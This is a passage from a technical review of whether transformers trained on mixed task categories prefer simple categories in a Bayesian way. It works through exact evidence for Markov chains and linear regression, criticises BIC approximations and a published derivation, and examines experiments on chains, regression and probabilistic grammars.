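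Language models do not fully meet any of these conditions. Genewein and colleagues (2025) list limited expressivity, limited data, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar inputs as reasons why large models may fall short of the Bayesian ideal, but argue that better models will come closer to it. The identity supports this for average loss on a fixed training distribution, but it allows large errors in rare contexts. If one type of context makes up 1% of the positions, a divergence of 0.1 nats there adds only 0.001 nats to the average loss.

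### What a low loss leaves open

Even if a network reached the optimum, we would not know from that how it computes its predictions (see the first section). Feder and Urbanke also warn that agreement in loss "does not establish posterior computation."

A network's excess loss shows the size of its error but not the direction. In the table above, the answers 0.630 and 0.750 have nearly the same excess loss, but the first puts too much weight on the simple category and the second puts too much on the complex one. A network with a small remaining error could therefore favour simplicity more or less than Bayesian selection does.

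Feder and Urbanke attribute the preference for nested simple categories to the prior over sources, and expect a network to show the same preference to the extent that its predictions match the Bayesian predictor's. Where the predictions differ, they suggest that the architecture's bias toward certain predictors may determine the direction of the error. They propose separating the effects of the prior and the architecture by comparing the network's category weights with the Bayesian ones in contexts where the evidence is nearly balanced.

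### Next-token loss as a code length

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, instead derive a preference for simplicity from data compression. They use prequential coding, a method of sending data while learning to predict it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the principle to work by Dawid and Rissanen. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain prequential coding with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who start with the same untrained model and learning procedure. Alice encodes the first item using the model's prediction, which takes −log₂ p bits if the model gave that item probability p. Both then update their models on the item, and Alice encodes the next one with the improved prediction. At the end, Bob has all the data and can reconstruct the final model,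 although Alice never sent it.

The total number of bits is the prequential code length. A transformer's summed next-token loss has the same form, with its fixed weights acting as the learning procedure and its activations after reading the context acting as the current model. For a Bayesian predictor within one category, the total also equals the negative log evidence, by the chain rule of probability. In the example 0 1 0 1 0, the coin category needs log₂ 30 bits for the last four symbols, and the chain category needs log₂ 9 bits.

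| Category | Prequential code length (bits) | Length using the final predictor throughout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 4.91 | 4.00 | 0.91 |
| Chain | 3.17 | 1.66 | 1.51 |

The last column is the regret, the extra code length from having to learn along the way. Yang and colleagues interpret it as a penalty for model complexity. The chain has more to learn and a higher regret, but it fits these data so much better that its total code length is lower. A short code therefore requires both a good fit and a model that the learner can find from little data.

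The loss exactly equals the code length, but the further claim by Elmoznino and colleagues, that lowering the loss also favours simpler inferred models, is less secure. They define a model's complexity as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The code length plus the length of a program for the learner is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the data. A transformer is not a short program, so they train it on many data sets to stop it from storing one. Yang and colleagues point out that the message encodes only the data, not the parameters, and that earlier claims that it "contains" the model's description were heuristic. They prove a version of the claim for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Their theorem concerns weights produced by training, and extending it to a model held in a transformer's activations would require a separate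 argument.

### Experiments on compression and simplicity

To test their account, Elmoznino and colleagues trained the same type of transformer in two ways. One version predicted the label of a new input, as usual. The other predicted the label of an input already in its context, which rewards only fitting past data. To prevent simple copying, both versions had to compress the context into a short vector before answering. The tasks were noisy linear regression with three inputs, sums of three sine waves, and a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight-digit codes. The researchers trained the models on 10,000 tasks and tested them on 100 others.

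On all three tasks, the usual objective gave lower error on new inputs when the context was short. This advantage persisted to longer contexts on harder tasks, but disappeared once the context was long enough. On noisy straight lines and cubic curves, the model trained on past data fit the noise, while the model trained with the usual objective stayed close to the true function.

These results show that the training objective matters, but they do not favour compression over the Bayesian account. The curves used in training never exceeded degree one in one experiment and degree three in the other. A Bayesian predictor whose prior matched those curves would also avoid higher-degree terms.

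In another comparison, Elmoznino and colleagues trained networks on sequences from hidden Markov models, scoring either every prediction or only those in the second half of each sequence. The second group did worse on short contexts, but the two groups did not differ significantly beyond 100 tokens, half the maximum length. The loss identity predicts this pattern, since training did not directly reward the second group for predicting well at early positions.

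They also found three shortcomings in current in-context learners:

- In-context learners can underfit. Ordinary networks trained from scratch on each data set did worse with few examples but caught up with more, and on Mastermind they overtook the transformer. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that a single pass through a fixed network gives it too little computation and capacity to fit a difficult task.
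- Performance depends on the architecture. On Mastermind, only a transformer without the compressed vector did well, but state-space models, which update a fixed-size memory, beat it on the hidden Markov sequences.
- A good learner for one set of tasks may fail on another. GPT-4o, prompted with Mastermind examples, did worse than small networks trained on the game and worse than a baseline that used only the frequencies of past answers. That model is now several generations old, so the result says little about current ones.

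Elmoznino and colleagues consider their compression account more general than the Bayesian one because it does not require a defined distribution over tasks. They object that an unknown prior can be used to explain any result after the fact. This objection is strong for models trained on natural text but weak for controlled experiments, where the prior is known. The compression account has a similar weakness when it relies on unspecified properties of the architecture. For example, Elmoznino and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that some networks depart from the Bayesian predictor because they lack the capacity to store a complicated prior.

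### A simple predictor and a simple category

In this account, simplicity is a property of the predictor that a network infers from its context. Deora and colleagues regard this as fundamentally different from their own question, which concerns a choice between categories defined in advance. The two are compatible, because if the training data contain both order-1 and order-3 chains, the posterior-weighted mixture has the shortest average code, and minimising code length therefore also produces the category weighting. But Elmoznino and colleagues did not test a simple category against a complex one that contains it. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) later applied the compression argument to a different subject, the features that networks learn during ordinary training.

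A transformer trained only on order-3 chains shows how the two ideas differ. It could achieve the shortest possible average code for its training data by estimating order-3 tables as efficiently as the data allow. Given a sequence from an order-1 chain, this optimal predictor would still use smoothed tetragram statistics, because the order-1 category had no prior probability in its training.

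## The calculation for Markov chains and linear regression

The best prediction for a mixture of categories depends on the evidence for each category, which can be calculated exactly in both standard tests, Markov chains and linear regression. Deora and colleagues instead use BIC for Markov chains, and their derivation for regression contains two errors. Their conclusion that the posterior settles on the simple category when that category produced the context still holds under the exact calculations, but the strength of the preference often differs greatly from what the published formulas give.

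### Exact evidence for a Markov chain

For an order-s chain over V symbols, let n_cv be the number of times symbol v follows the string c of s symbols in the context X, and let n_c be the total for that string. With a uniform Dirichlet prior on every row, which is the formal name for drawing rows uniformly at random, and with uniformly random starting symbols, the evidence is

$$p(X \mid s) = \frac{1}{V^s} \prod_c \frac{(V-1)!\, \prod_v n_{cv}!}{(n_c + V - 1)!}.$$

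Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler derive the product for general Dirichlet priors in *Inferring Markov Chains*. The product extends the coin's factorial formula to more symbols and more rows. Each row contributes a separate factor because the rows are independent under the prior. Observations in one row therefore carry no information about another, as *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) points out.

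The sixteen-letter string from the first section illustrates the formula. Under order 1, A is followed by B five times and by C once, which gives a factor of 1/168. The rows for B and C give 1/210 and 1/60. Under order 3, three triples occur more than once before another letter, and their factors are 1/30, 1/12 and 1/6. Six triples occur once and contribute 1/3 each, while the 18 triples that never occur contribute a factor of 1. With the starting letters included, the evidence is 1 in 6,350,400 for order 1 and 1 in 42,515,280 for order 3, which gives the ratio of 6.7 reported earlier.

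Leaving out the starting letters would reverse the result, making it 1.3 to 1 in favor of order 3. The order-1 product would then cover fifteen letters and the order-3 product only thirteen, and a probability for fewer letters is naturally larger. Two evidence values are comparable only if they cover the same data, and this also applies to regression.

### The BIC penalty at 300 tokens

For long contexts, Deora and colleagues approximate the log evidence by

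$$\log p(X \mid s) \approx \sum_t \log \hat{p}(x_t \mid x_{t-s}, \ldots, x_{t-1}) - \frac{V^s (V-1)}{2} \log T,$$

where T is the number of tokens and p̂ stands for the next-symbol frequencies in the context itself. Their main Markov experiment used 3 symbols and 300 tokens, so the penalty is 17.1 nats for the 6 free parameters of order 1 and 154.0 nats for the 54 of order 3. If both orders fitted equally well, the difference of 136.9 nats would favour order 1 by a factor of about 10⁵⁹.

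The exact formula gives a much smaller penalty than BIC. With 300 tokens, each of the 27 triples occurs about 11 times on average. Suppose one triple has successor counts of 4, 4 and 3. The row's best log likelihood is −11.99 and its log evidence is −13.71, so the penalty for averaging over all possible rows is 1.72 nats. BIC's penalty for the same row is 5.70 nats.

As in the coin example, the choice of n causes most of the excess, because BIC uses the logarithm of 300 for a row with only 11 observations. Kontoyiannis (2023), in *Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees*, gives bounds that use each row's own count, for a slightly different prior that gives more weight to lopsided rows. With three symbols, the penalty for a row with M observations is between log M and log M + log 3 nats, or 2.40 to 3.50 nats for M = 11. A row with no observations adds no penalty, whereas BIC penalizes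 it in full.

### Fit gained by chance

Deora and colleagues treat the two likelihood terms as approximately equal when the source has order 1. But in a finite sequence, the order-3 table always fits at least slightly better, because its extra rows can match chance variations in the counts. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (2014) found that higher orders kept giving higher likelihoods even on random paths.

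To see the size of this effect in an idealised case, suppose all three letters are always equally likely (a special case of an order-1 chain) and each triple has exactly 11 successors. The table gives averages over the random successors, in nats. It leaves out the first three letters so that both orders cover the same 297 letters.

| | Order 1 | Order 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIC penalty | 17.11 | 154.00 | 136.89 |
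| Exact penalty | 11.25 | 50.71 | 39.46 |
| Fit gained by chance | 3.02 | 29.35 | 26.33 |

Subtracting the chance fit from the penalty leaves order 1 ahead by 110.6 nats under BIC but only 13.1 nats under the exact evidence. BIC therefore favors the right order but greatly overstates its lead. A lead of 13.1 nats still corresponds to odds of about 500,000 to 1, so a Bayesian predictor would rely almost entirely on bigram statistics.

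Van Handel (2009) notes in *On the minimal penalty for Markov order estimation* that, as the sequence grows, twice the gain over the true source approaches a chi-squared distribution, whose average equals the number of free parameters. The 48 extra parameters should therefore gain about 24 nats by chance, slightly less than the 26.33 in the table.

The pattern is less reliable in short sequences. Pethel and Hahs (2013), in *Exact test for Markov order*, applied a chi-squared test to simulated chains with four symbols. The test should have wrongly rejected the true order 5% of the time, but it did so 22% of the time for order-3 chains with 200 observations and 77% of the time for order-4 chains with 800 observations. An exact test, which compared each sequence with random rearrangements that had the same lower-order counts, stayed close to 5% in both cases.

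### When a needless order costs little

With the same source but only about 30 tokens, BIC can favour the category that the exact evidence disfavours. Suppose each triple occurs exactly once before another letter. The order-3 category then has no relevant counts, so it gives every letter a probability of 1/3, which is correct for this source. The order-1 category does have counts, and accidental imbalances in them move its predictions away from 1/3. The exact evidence favours order 3 by about 2 nats on average, while BIC favours order 1 by more than 50 nats.

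This source is not typical of the order-1 category, since randomly drawn rows are seldom so even. It is also known to cause problems when a chain's order is chosen from evidence. *Divergence rates of Markov order estimators and their application to statistical estimation* (2013) reports that one such method, applied to independent and uniformly distributed symbols, selects ever higher orders as the sequence grows. BIC eventually selects the right order. The problem arises only when the order has no upper limit, and the transformer experiments do have one. Kontoyiannis proves that, with a fixed maximum memory, the posterior probability of the smallest correct model approaches 1.

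In an example from Strelioff and colleagues, an unnecessarily high order stays plausible for longer. In their binary chain, a 0 is always followed by a 1, while a 1 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. They compared orders 1 to 4 with equal priors, using average counts instead of random samples. Order 1 was the most probable given a reasonable amount of data, but they saw a risk of overfitting with 100 symbols or fewer.

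The exact formula shows why. The pair 00 never occurs, and the pair 10 has the same successors as a single 0. Moving to order 2 therefore only splits the row for 1 into two rows, which lowers the evidence only a little. With average counts, the evidence favours order 1 over order 2 by about 3 to 1 after 100 symbols and 10 to 1 after 1,000. BIC counts two extra parameters, so it gives ratios of 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 at the same lengths.

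### Why a true order-3 source wins eventually

When the source really has order 3, the longer memory improves the prediction of each new token by a certain amount on average. Call this amount c, in nats per token. It equals the uncertainty about the next symbol given the last symbol, minus the uncertainty given the last three. The total gain is therefore about cT, while BIC's extra penalty grows only with the logarithm of T:

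$$\log \frac{p(X \mid 3)}{p(X \mid 1)} \approx cT - \frac{(V^3 - V)(V-1)}{2} \log T.$$

For three symbols, the penalty term is 24 log T. However small c is, the linear term eventually exceeds it.

van Handel's results establish both halves of this argument. An order that is too low loses log likelihood in proportion to the length of the sequence. The gain from needless orders grows no faster than log log T, as long as the highest order considered rises slowly enough with T. BIC's penalty grows at a rate between these two, so it eventually rejects both kinds of wrong order.

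In a simulated binary sequence of 1,024 symbols, *Relative Entropy and Statistics* (2008) found that extending the memory from two symbols to three raised the best log likelihood by 55 nats. A fourth symbol added 6 nats and a fifth added 9. BIC's penalty rises by 14, 28 and 55 nats for these three extensions, so only the third symbol's gain exceeds the added penalty.

The value of c depends on the chain, although Deora and colleagues call it a universal constant. It is close to zero when the nine order-3 rows that share a last letter are nearly alike. With c = 0.001, BIC would favour order 3 only after about 300,000 tokens. Pethel and Hahs found that filling a table with uniform random numbers and normalising the rows tended to produce only weak dependence on the oldest symbol, particularly with many symbols or a long memory. They increased the contrast between the probabilities to get stronger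 dependence.

For order-3 tables with uniform Dirichlet rows, c is typically around 0.24 if all triples are about equally common. At 300 tokens, order 3 then gains about 70 nats from real structure and 26 by chance. BIC penalises order 3 by an extra 137 nats, so it wrongly favours order 1 by about 40 nats. The exact penalty is only about 56 nats larger for order 3 than for order 1, so the exact evidence favours order 3 by about 41 nats. BIC would not favour order 3 until roughly 530 tokens.

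Deora and colleagues' argument is therefore correct for long enough sequences, but its BIC formula does not explain their result at 300 tokens. At that length, their trained network used tetragram statistics on order-3 sequences, as the exact evidence would predict for typical chains.

The size of the penalty also depends on drawing all 27 rows independently. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* considers a hierarchical prior, under which rows that share their most recent symbols tend to be similar. An order-3 category with that prior would predict order-1 sequences better, so the evidence against it would build up more slowly. Another alternative is the variable-memory chain, which uses a long memory only after certain symbols. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-symbol example with a memory of up to five symbols that needs only 26 parameters,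 compared with 486 for the full order-5 table.

### Evidence for linear regression

In the regression test, the complex category uses all d features and the simple one uses only the first d/2. Place the inputs that a category uses in a matrix A, with one row per example and one column per feature, and let y be the list of T labels. Each weight has a standard normal prior, and each label may include independent noise with variance v. Every label is then a sum of normally distributed terms, so the labels jointly follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance AA′ + vI, where A′ is the transpose of A and I is the identity matrix. The log evidence is

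$$\log p(y \mid A) = -\frac{1}{2} \left[ T \log 2\pi + \log \det(AA' + vI) + y'(AA' + vI)^{-1} y \right].$$

*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives this formula in a more general form, and *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) gives an equivalent one based on A′A. The last term measures how poorly the labels fit the category. The determinant supplies the Occam penalty by measuring how widely the category spreads its probability over possible labels. The inputs have the same distribution in both categories, so their probability cancels out of the Bayes factor.

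Take two features, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) and labels 1 and 1. The simple category uses only the first feature, which is 1 in both examples, so it expects two labels that are equal apart from noise. In the complex category, the two labels are independent. The covariance matrices are

$$\text{simple: } \begin{pmatrix} 1+v & 1 \\ 1 & 1+v \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{complex: } \begin{pmatrix} 2+v & 0 \\ 0 & 2+v \end{pmatrix}.$$

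The misfit term is 2/(2 + v) for both, so only the determinants differ. They are v(2 + v) and (2 + v)², which gives a Bayes factor for the simple category of

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{2+v}{v}}.$$

This is 14.2 for v = 0.01 and 141 for v = 0.0001. Both categories fit the labels equally well, but the simple one predicted that the labels would nearly coincide. That prediction becomes more precise as the noise decreases.

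With v = 0.01, labels of 1 and 0 would favour the complex category over the simple one by about 4.5 billion to 1. If the labels average 1, the evidence favours neither category when they differ by 0.33, which is 2.3 times the standard deviation that noise alone would produce.

### The noiseless limit

Deora and colleagues add no noise to their labels. As v approaches zero in the example, the Bayes factor grows without limit. Without noise, the two labels are always equal under the simple category, but under the complex category they are drawn independently from a continuous distribution and so are equal with probability zero.

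The same applies with more features. In the simple category, d/2 weights determine all the labels, so the first d/2 examples fix the labels of the rest. In the complex category, this takes d examples. With more than d/2 examples, the complex category therefore gives probability zero to the set of all labels that fit the simple category. If the labels fit, the Bayes factor is infinite and the posterior of the simple category is 1. If the weights came from the complex category, the labels almost certainly don't fit, and this posterior is 0. With small noise, each example beyond d/2, up to d, multiplies the Bayes factor for labels that fit by a number proportional to 1/√v.

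With d/2 examples or fewer, the Bayes factor stays finite even without noise. The two-feature problem in the first section had one example, and the simple category's posterior was only 0.60. For prompts from the simple category with exactly d/2 examples, the log Bayes factor averages 2.5 nats when d = 10 and 4.9 nats when d = 20, the two sizes that Deora and colleagues tested, and it becomes infinite with one more example.

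This limits what noiseless regression can show about a trained network. With between d/2 and d examples, a network could match the Bayesian answer without comparing any probabilities, by checking whether the first d/2 features fit the labels exactly and using them if they do. Prompts with noise, or with at most d/2 examples, can distinguish this shortcut from weighing the two categories by their probabilities.

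### Two errors in the published derivation

In appendix B.3, Deora and colleagues compare the two categories without noise, for d/2 or more examples but fewer than d. Their formulas are

$$L_{d/2} = \frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|w_{d/2}\|^2\right)}{(2\pi)^{d/4}\sqrt{\det(A_{d/2}' A_{d/2})}}, \qquad L_d = \frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|w_d\|^2\right)}{(2\pi)^{T/2}\sqrt{\det(A_d A_d')}},$$

where w_{d/2} and w_d are the least-squares weights for each category.

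The first error is that L_{d/2} is a density on a space of d/2 dimensions, while L_d is a density on a space of T dimensions. A density is a probability per unit of something, such as length on a line or area in a plane. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that likelihood ratios compare densities defined relative to a common reference measure. The ratio of these two densities is therefore a valid Bayes factor only when T = d/2.

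For the example with labels 1 and 1, the published formulas give a ratio of 3.5, although the true Bayes factor without noise is infinite. Expressing the same labels in units one tenth the size would change the ratio to 35, but a Bayes factor cannot depend on the units. *On the definition of likelihood function* (2019) describes a remedy by Gottardo and Raftery, which adds the two reference measures and uses the sum for both distributions. The complex category's density is then zero on labels that fit the simple category, which gives the correct, infinite Bayes factor.

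The second error is a reversed inequality. Deora and colleagues state that w_d is longer than w_{d/2}. But w_d is by definition the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, and w_{d/2}, with zeros added for the unused features, also fits them, so w_d cannot be longer. In the two-feature problem from the first section, the squared lengths are 0.2 for w_d and 1 for w_{d/2}. The exponential terms therefore favour the complex category.

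The paper's conclusion holds despite both errors. A correct comparison gives an infinite preference for the simple category whenever there are more than d/2 examples and the labels fit that category. Even within the published formulas, correcting the inequality changes little when d is large. The exponential terms favour the complex category by (d − T)/4 nats on average, which is 1.25 nats for 15 examples with 20 features. But the determinant terms favour the simple category by an amount that grows in proportion to d log d when T is a fixed fraction of d above one half.

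## Controlled tests with nested task categories

Deora and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on pairs of nested categories, using Markov chains, linear regression and small grammars. They checked which category's answer the networks gave when the context came from the simpler category. Earlier experiments had shown that one transformer could learn several families of tasks, but most did not isolate the effect of complexity.

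### Earlier work on mixtures of task families

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on prompts drawn from several families of functions. Their most exact test used two families of noiseless linear regression with ten features. The first weight was fixed at 3 in one family and −3 in the other, while the remaining nine came from a standard normal distribution in both.

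The best estimate of the first weight depends on the category posterior. If each family supplies an equal share of the training prompts, the estimate is 0 before any examples. Suppose the first example has a first feature of 1, the squares of its other features sum to 9, and its label is 3. The odds are then 7.4 to 1 for the family with weight 3, and the best estimate rises to 2.3. To find the weights implied by the transformer's predictions, Panwar and colleagues gave the transformer 20 new inputs and solved the resulting equations. The implied weights almost exactly matched the Bayesian ones at every prompt length. When the first feature was zero in every example, the prompt contained no information about the family, and the implied first weight stayed near 0. When two thirds of the training prompts came from the family with weight 3, the implied first weight started near 1, the correct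 average.

This experiment is good evidence that a transformer can weight categories correctly, but it doesn't test Occam's razor because the two families spread their probability equally widely over possible labels. The determinant terms therefore cancel when their marginal likelihoods are compared, and the result depends only on the fit.

Panwar and colleagues also tested a nested mixture of curves built from sine and cosine waves, in ten families with maximum frequencies from 1 to 10. The smallest family had 3 coefficients and the largest had 21. After two examples, the transformer's predicted curves contained mostly low frequencies, and with enough examples they contained the correct ones. A transformer trained only on the largest family showed no preference for low frequencies. Panwar and colleagues attribute the preference to the training data, in which frequency 1 appears in all ten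 families and frequency 10 in only one. Two examples do little to distinguish the families, so this imbalance can explain the early preference without any penalty for complexity.

Another experiment reversed the arrangement. All five families contained frequency 5, but only the largest contained frequency 1. In short prompts, the transformer now favoured high frequencies. The paper calls this a "complexity bias", but the smallest family contained only frequency 5, so the transformer was still favouring the functions found in the smallest families, although these functions were the least smooth.

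A third mixture combined ordinary linear regression with a sparse version in which only three weights were nonzero. At first, the transformer used ordinary least squares for both. The labels varied much more in the ordinary prompts, and Panwar and colleagues suspected that these prompts dominated the training signal. When they rescaled the labels to equal variance, raised the share of sparse prompts to 87%, or trained for much longer, the transformer learned both tasks. A network can therefore fail to favour a simple category because of how it was trained, even when the Bayesian predictor would favour it.

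### Markov chains of different orders

In the main experiment by Deora and colleagues, a transformer with six layers, six attention heads per layer and 192-dimensional vectors learned to predict sequences of 300 symbols from a three-symbol alphabet. Each sequence came from an order-1 or order-3 Markov chain with equal probability, and each had a new transition table with rows drawn uniformly at random.

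Drawing new tables matters because a network can memorise a limited set of sources. Panwar and colleagues showed this with noisy linear regression, repeating an earlier experiment by Raventós and colleagues. When training used at most 64 weight vectors, the network treated new prompts as if one of those vectors had produced them. With 4,096 or more, its predictions matched the Bayesian answer for the full normal distribution of weights. With an intermediate number of vectors, the network first learned the general solution and then partly lost it as training continued.

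To test the Markov network, Deora and colleagues gave it sequences from unseen chains and recorded its probabilities for the next symbol. They measured the KL divergence to these probabilities from each of four candidates: a uniform guess and the context's bigram, trigram and tetragram frequencies.

Only the order-1 sequences test a preference for simplicity, because a network that always used tetragram frequencies would do well on the order-3 ones.

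After enough training, the network's output was closest to the bigram frequencies on order-1 sequences and to the tetragram frequencies on order-3 sequences. In a version of the experiment with orders 1 and 2, using 200-symbol sequences and a two-layer network with 20 heads and 320-dimensional vectors, the output was closest to bigram frequencies on order-1 sequences and to trigram frequencies on order-2 sequences. By contrast, a network trained only on order-3 chains did not switch to bigram frequencies when given order-1 sequences.

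Deora and colleagues present these results mainly as curves, but they give numbers for a network trained on 400-symbol sequences and tested at 300 symbols. The second-closest candidate was about 2.6 times as far from the network's output as the closest one on order-1 sequences, and about 2.1 times as far on order-3 sequences.

### What closeness to n-gram frequencies can show

The candidates are raw frequencies, whereas the best predictor for a known order uses smoothed ones, as *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* also notes. Adding one to each of the three counts in a row with n observations is the same as mixing the raw frequencies with a uniform guess of weight 3/(n + 3). At 300 symbols, a typical bigram row has about 100 observations, so the uniform guess gets a weight of 3%. A typical tetragram row has about 11, so the weight rises to 21%.

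At this length, smoothing matters much more for order 3 than for order 1, contrary to Deora and colleagues' description of it as negligible and essentially independent of the order. For uniformly random rows with these numbers of observations, the best order-3 predictor is on average 0.043 nats from the raw tetragram frequencies, while the best order-1 predictor is only 0.001 nats from the raw bigram frequencies. Some of the remaining distance on order-3 sequences may therefore be correct smoothing, and a network that matched the raw frequencies exactly would predict less well.

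Closeness to the bigram frequencies is also a poor measure of the category posterior. For small differences, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. In the previous section's example with equally likely letters, the bigram and tetragram frequencies are about 0.1 nats apart at 300 symbols. A network that gave the tetragram frequencies a weight of 10% would be only about 0.001 nats from the bigram frequencies. The exact posterior would give order 3 a weight of about two in a million, but the network and the exact posterior would look almost the same on a plot.

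Selecting the right order does not require Bayesian model comparison either. Akaike's criterion penalises order 3 by 48 nats more than order 1. By the estimates in the previous section, order 3 gains about 26 nats of fit by chance on order-1 data and about 96 nats in total on typical order-3 data. Akaike's criterion would therefore choose the correct order in both cases, as the exact evidence does. The experiment shows that the network favours the simple category when it should, but it does not distinguish Bayesian model comparison from other rules that would make the same choices.

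Two studies from 2026 measure category weighting more directly, though neither repeats the comparison of order 1 with order 3. Dalal and colleagues use nested and non-nested categories of functions, and Feder and Urbanke use a mixture of three families of 64-symbol chains. Feder and Urbanke also cite 2026 work by Zhou and colleagues on chains whose memory length depends on the recent symbols.

### Linear regression with half the features

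Deora and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on regression tasks with 10 or 20 features and up to 39 examples per prompt. At first, only a quarter of the regression weights were nonzero, and the number of nonzero weights rose by two every 2,000 steps. Once half the weights were nonzero, half of the prompts in each batch stayed at that level, while the number in the other prompts kept rising until all the weights were nonzero. Without this schedule, a transformer trained on 20 features reached the same preference for the simple category but took much longer.

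Deora and colleagues compared the network's answer with two least-squares answers, one using all d features and one using only the first d/2. They divided each squared difference by d and averaged the results over 2,000 contexts, each with a new weight vector.

The informative contexts come from the simple category and have at least d/2 examples but fewer than d, so both solutions fit every example exactly. The solution with d/2 features recovers the true weights. The solution with d features captures only the part of the true vector that lies in the directions covered by the T inputs. On average, that part contains a fraction T/d of the true vector's squared length. Since the true vector has an average squared length of d/2, the average squared difference between the two answers, divided by d, is

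$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{T}{d}\right).$$

With 20 features, this is 0.25 for 10 examples, 0.125 for 15 and 0.025 for 19. It reaches zero at 20 examples, when both solutions equal the true weights. The test is therefore most sensitive near d/2 examples and loses sensitivity as more are added.

In this range, the networks' answers were much closer to the solution with d/2 features when the context came from the simple category. When it came from the complex category, they were closest to the solution with all d features.

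This is strong evidence of a preference for the simple category. But without noise in the labels, the exact-fit shortcut from the previous section would be enough to produce it.

Contexts with exactly d/2 examples are more ambiguous, but this would barely show in the published measure. With 10 features, the average log Bayes factor in these contexts corresponds to odds of about 12 to 1. In a context with those odds and the average difference between the two answers, the Bayesian prediction would be about 0.001 from the simple solution on the scale used in the plots.

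Noise would make the test harder. With many noisy examples, the Bayes factor favoring a true simple category grows roughly as n^(k/2), where n is the number of examples and k is the number of extra weights in the complex category. With 20 features, k = 10, so doubling n multiplies the Bayes factor by about 32. Wakayama and Suzuki allow noisy labels and prove that, in a mixture of task families, the posterior settles on the true family exponentially fast. That rate cannot hold for these nested categories when the simple category generates the data, because the complex category can eventually fit the data equally well. Adding noise would therefore produce more contexts with intermediate posteriors.

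### Probabilistic grammars

The third test uses probabilistic context-free grammars, which generate strings by repeatedly replacing symbols using rules chosen at random. The rules produce a pair of letters and then either add another pair or end the string. The complex grammar allows four pairs (ab, ba, aa and bb), each with its own probability. The simple grammar sets the probabilities of aa and bb to zero. Deora and colleagues drew the remaining probabilities from uniform Dirichlet distributions and joined strings into contexts of 50 tokens. They trained a transformer with four layers and four heads on contexts from both grammars.

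In the test contexts, every complete string consisted of one pair and an end marker, and the context stopped after the first letter of a new pair. If that letter is a, the simple grammar requires b next, while the complex grammar also allows another a. When the simple grammar had produced the context, the network's probabilities closely matched that grammar's. When the complex grammar had produced it, they were closer to the complex grammar's true probabilities than to the simple grammar's.

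Deora and colleagues do not calculate the evidence for this test, but it has a short formula. A single doubled pair, aa or bb, rules out the simple grammar. If a context has n complete strings and none contains a doubled pair, the simple grammar gives probability 1 to their absence. The complex grammar gives it an average probability of 6/((n + 2)(n + 3)). Both grammars divide the remaining probability between ab and ba in the same way, so the Bayes factor for the simple grammar, ignoring the unfinished pair, is

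$$B = \frac{(n+2)(n+3)}{6}.$$

A context of about 50 tokens has room for 16 complete strings, which gives odds of 57 to 1 if the two grammars are equally common in training. Fewer than 2% of complex-grammar contexts this long would lack a doubled pair. As in noiseless regression, a network could therefore do well with a simple check, here for any doubled pair.

But the evidence for the simple grammar builds up gradually, unlike in noiseless regression, so shorter contexts can test the weighting. With four complete strings, two of them ab and two ba, the odds for the simple grammar are 7 to 1. If the next pair starts with a, the probability that the next symbol is also a is 1/4 under the complex grammar and 1/32, or about 0.03, under the Bayesian mixture. A network that used only the simple grammar would give it a probability of zero.

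## Training and test conditions that change the preference

In the experiments above, both categories were equally common in training, the main networks were large enough to learn both, and every test prompt came from one of them. Deora and colleagues also varied these conditions, and only some of the changes alter the Bayesian prediction. This helps show whether the preference follows from the training distribution or reflects a poorly trained or undersized network.

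### Training on the complex category alone

When training includes only order-3 chains, the best predictor uses smoothed tetragram frequencies on every sequence. On an order-1 chain at 300 tokens, estimation error adds about 0.066 nats per token to the loss with tetragrams, but only 0.010 with bigrams.

The networks behaved as predicted. When tested on order-1 sequences, a network trained only on order-3 sequences gave outputs closest to the tetragram frequencies, and one trained only on order-2 sequences gave outputs closest to the trigram frequencies. A network trained only on regression with all 10 features gave answers close to the 10-feature least-squares solution, even when half of the true weights were zero.

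These results are evidence that the preference for simple statistics depends on what the transformer is trained on. If the architecture alone produced the preference, it should have appeared on order-1 prompts, since bigrams predict them better. Deora and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that the preference may be inherent to transformers "trained on diverse task distributions", and the experiment shows that this qualification is essential.

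The architecture may still have a smaller effect. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* shows that attention can count partial matches as well as exact ones. An earlier position that shares only two of the last three symbols still contributes to the prediction, but with less weight. Transformers trained on chains of a single order used this blending when their input had no start-of-sequence marker. With a marker, they could add a constant to every count, as the add-one rule does, and their predictions matched the Bayesian ones for independently drawn rows. Lower-order statistics can therefore influence a prediction without any comparison between categories. A test that only checks which n-gram frequencies are closest to the model's predictions would miss a small influence like this.

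### The share of each category in training

Changing the training mixture affects the Bayesian prediction only through the prior odds. Deora and colleagues varied the share of order-1 sequences from 0.1 to 0.9. At either extreme, the prior odds are 9 to 1, which shifts the log odds by only 2.2 nats. On a typical order-3 chain, the exact evidence at 300 tokens favours order 3 by about 41 nats, so a 90% share of order-1 sequences would reduce this lead only to 39. Each further token adds about 0.18 nats at that length, so a dozen more would offset the reduction. If the order-1 share were 10% instead, order 1's 13-nat lead in the example with equally likely letters would fall to 11, which still means odds of about 55,000 to 1. An ideal predictor would therefore behave almost identically at every share they tested.

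The networks matched this on order-1 sequences, where they learned bigram statistics even when such sequences were rare, but not on order-3 sequences. As the share of order-1 sequences rose, the networks needed more steps to learn tetragram statistics, and with a strong imbalance their predictions tended to stay close to those based on bigram statistics. With a batch size of 64 sequences instead of 32, they could still learn tetragram statistics at a higher share of order-1 sequences.

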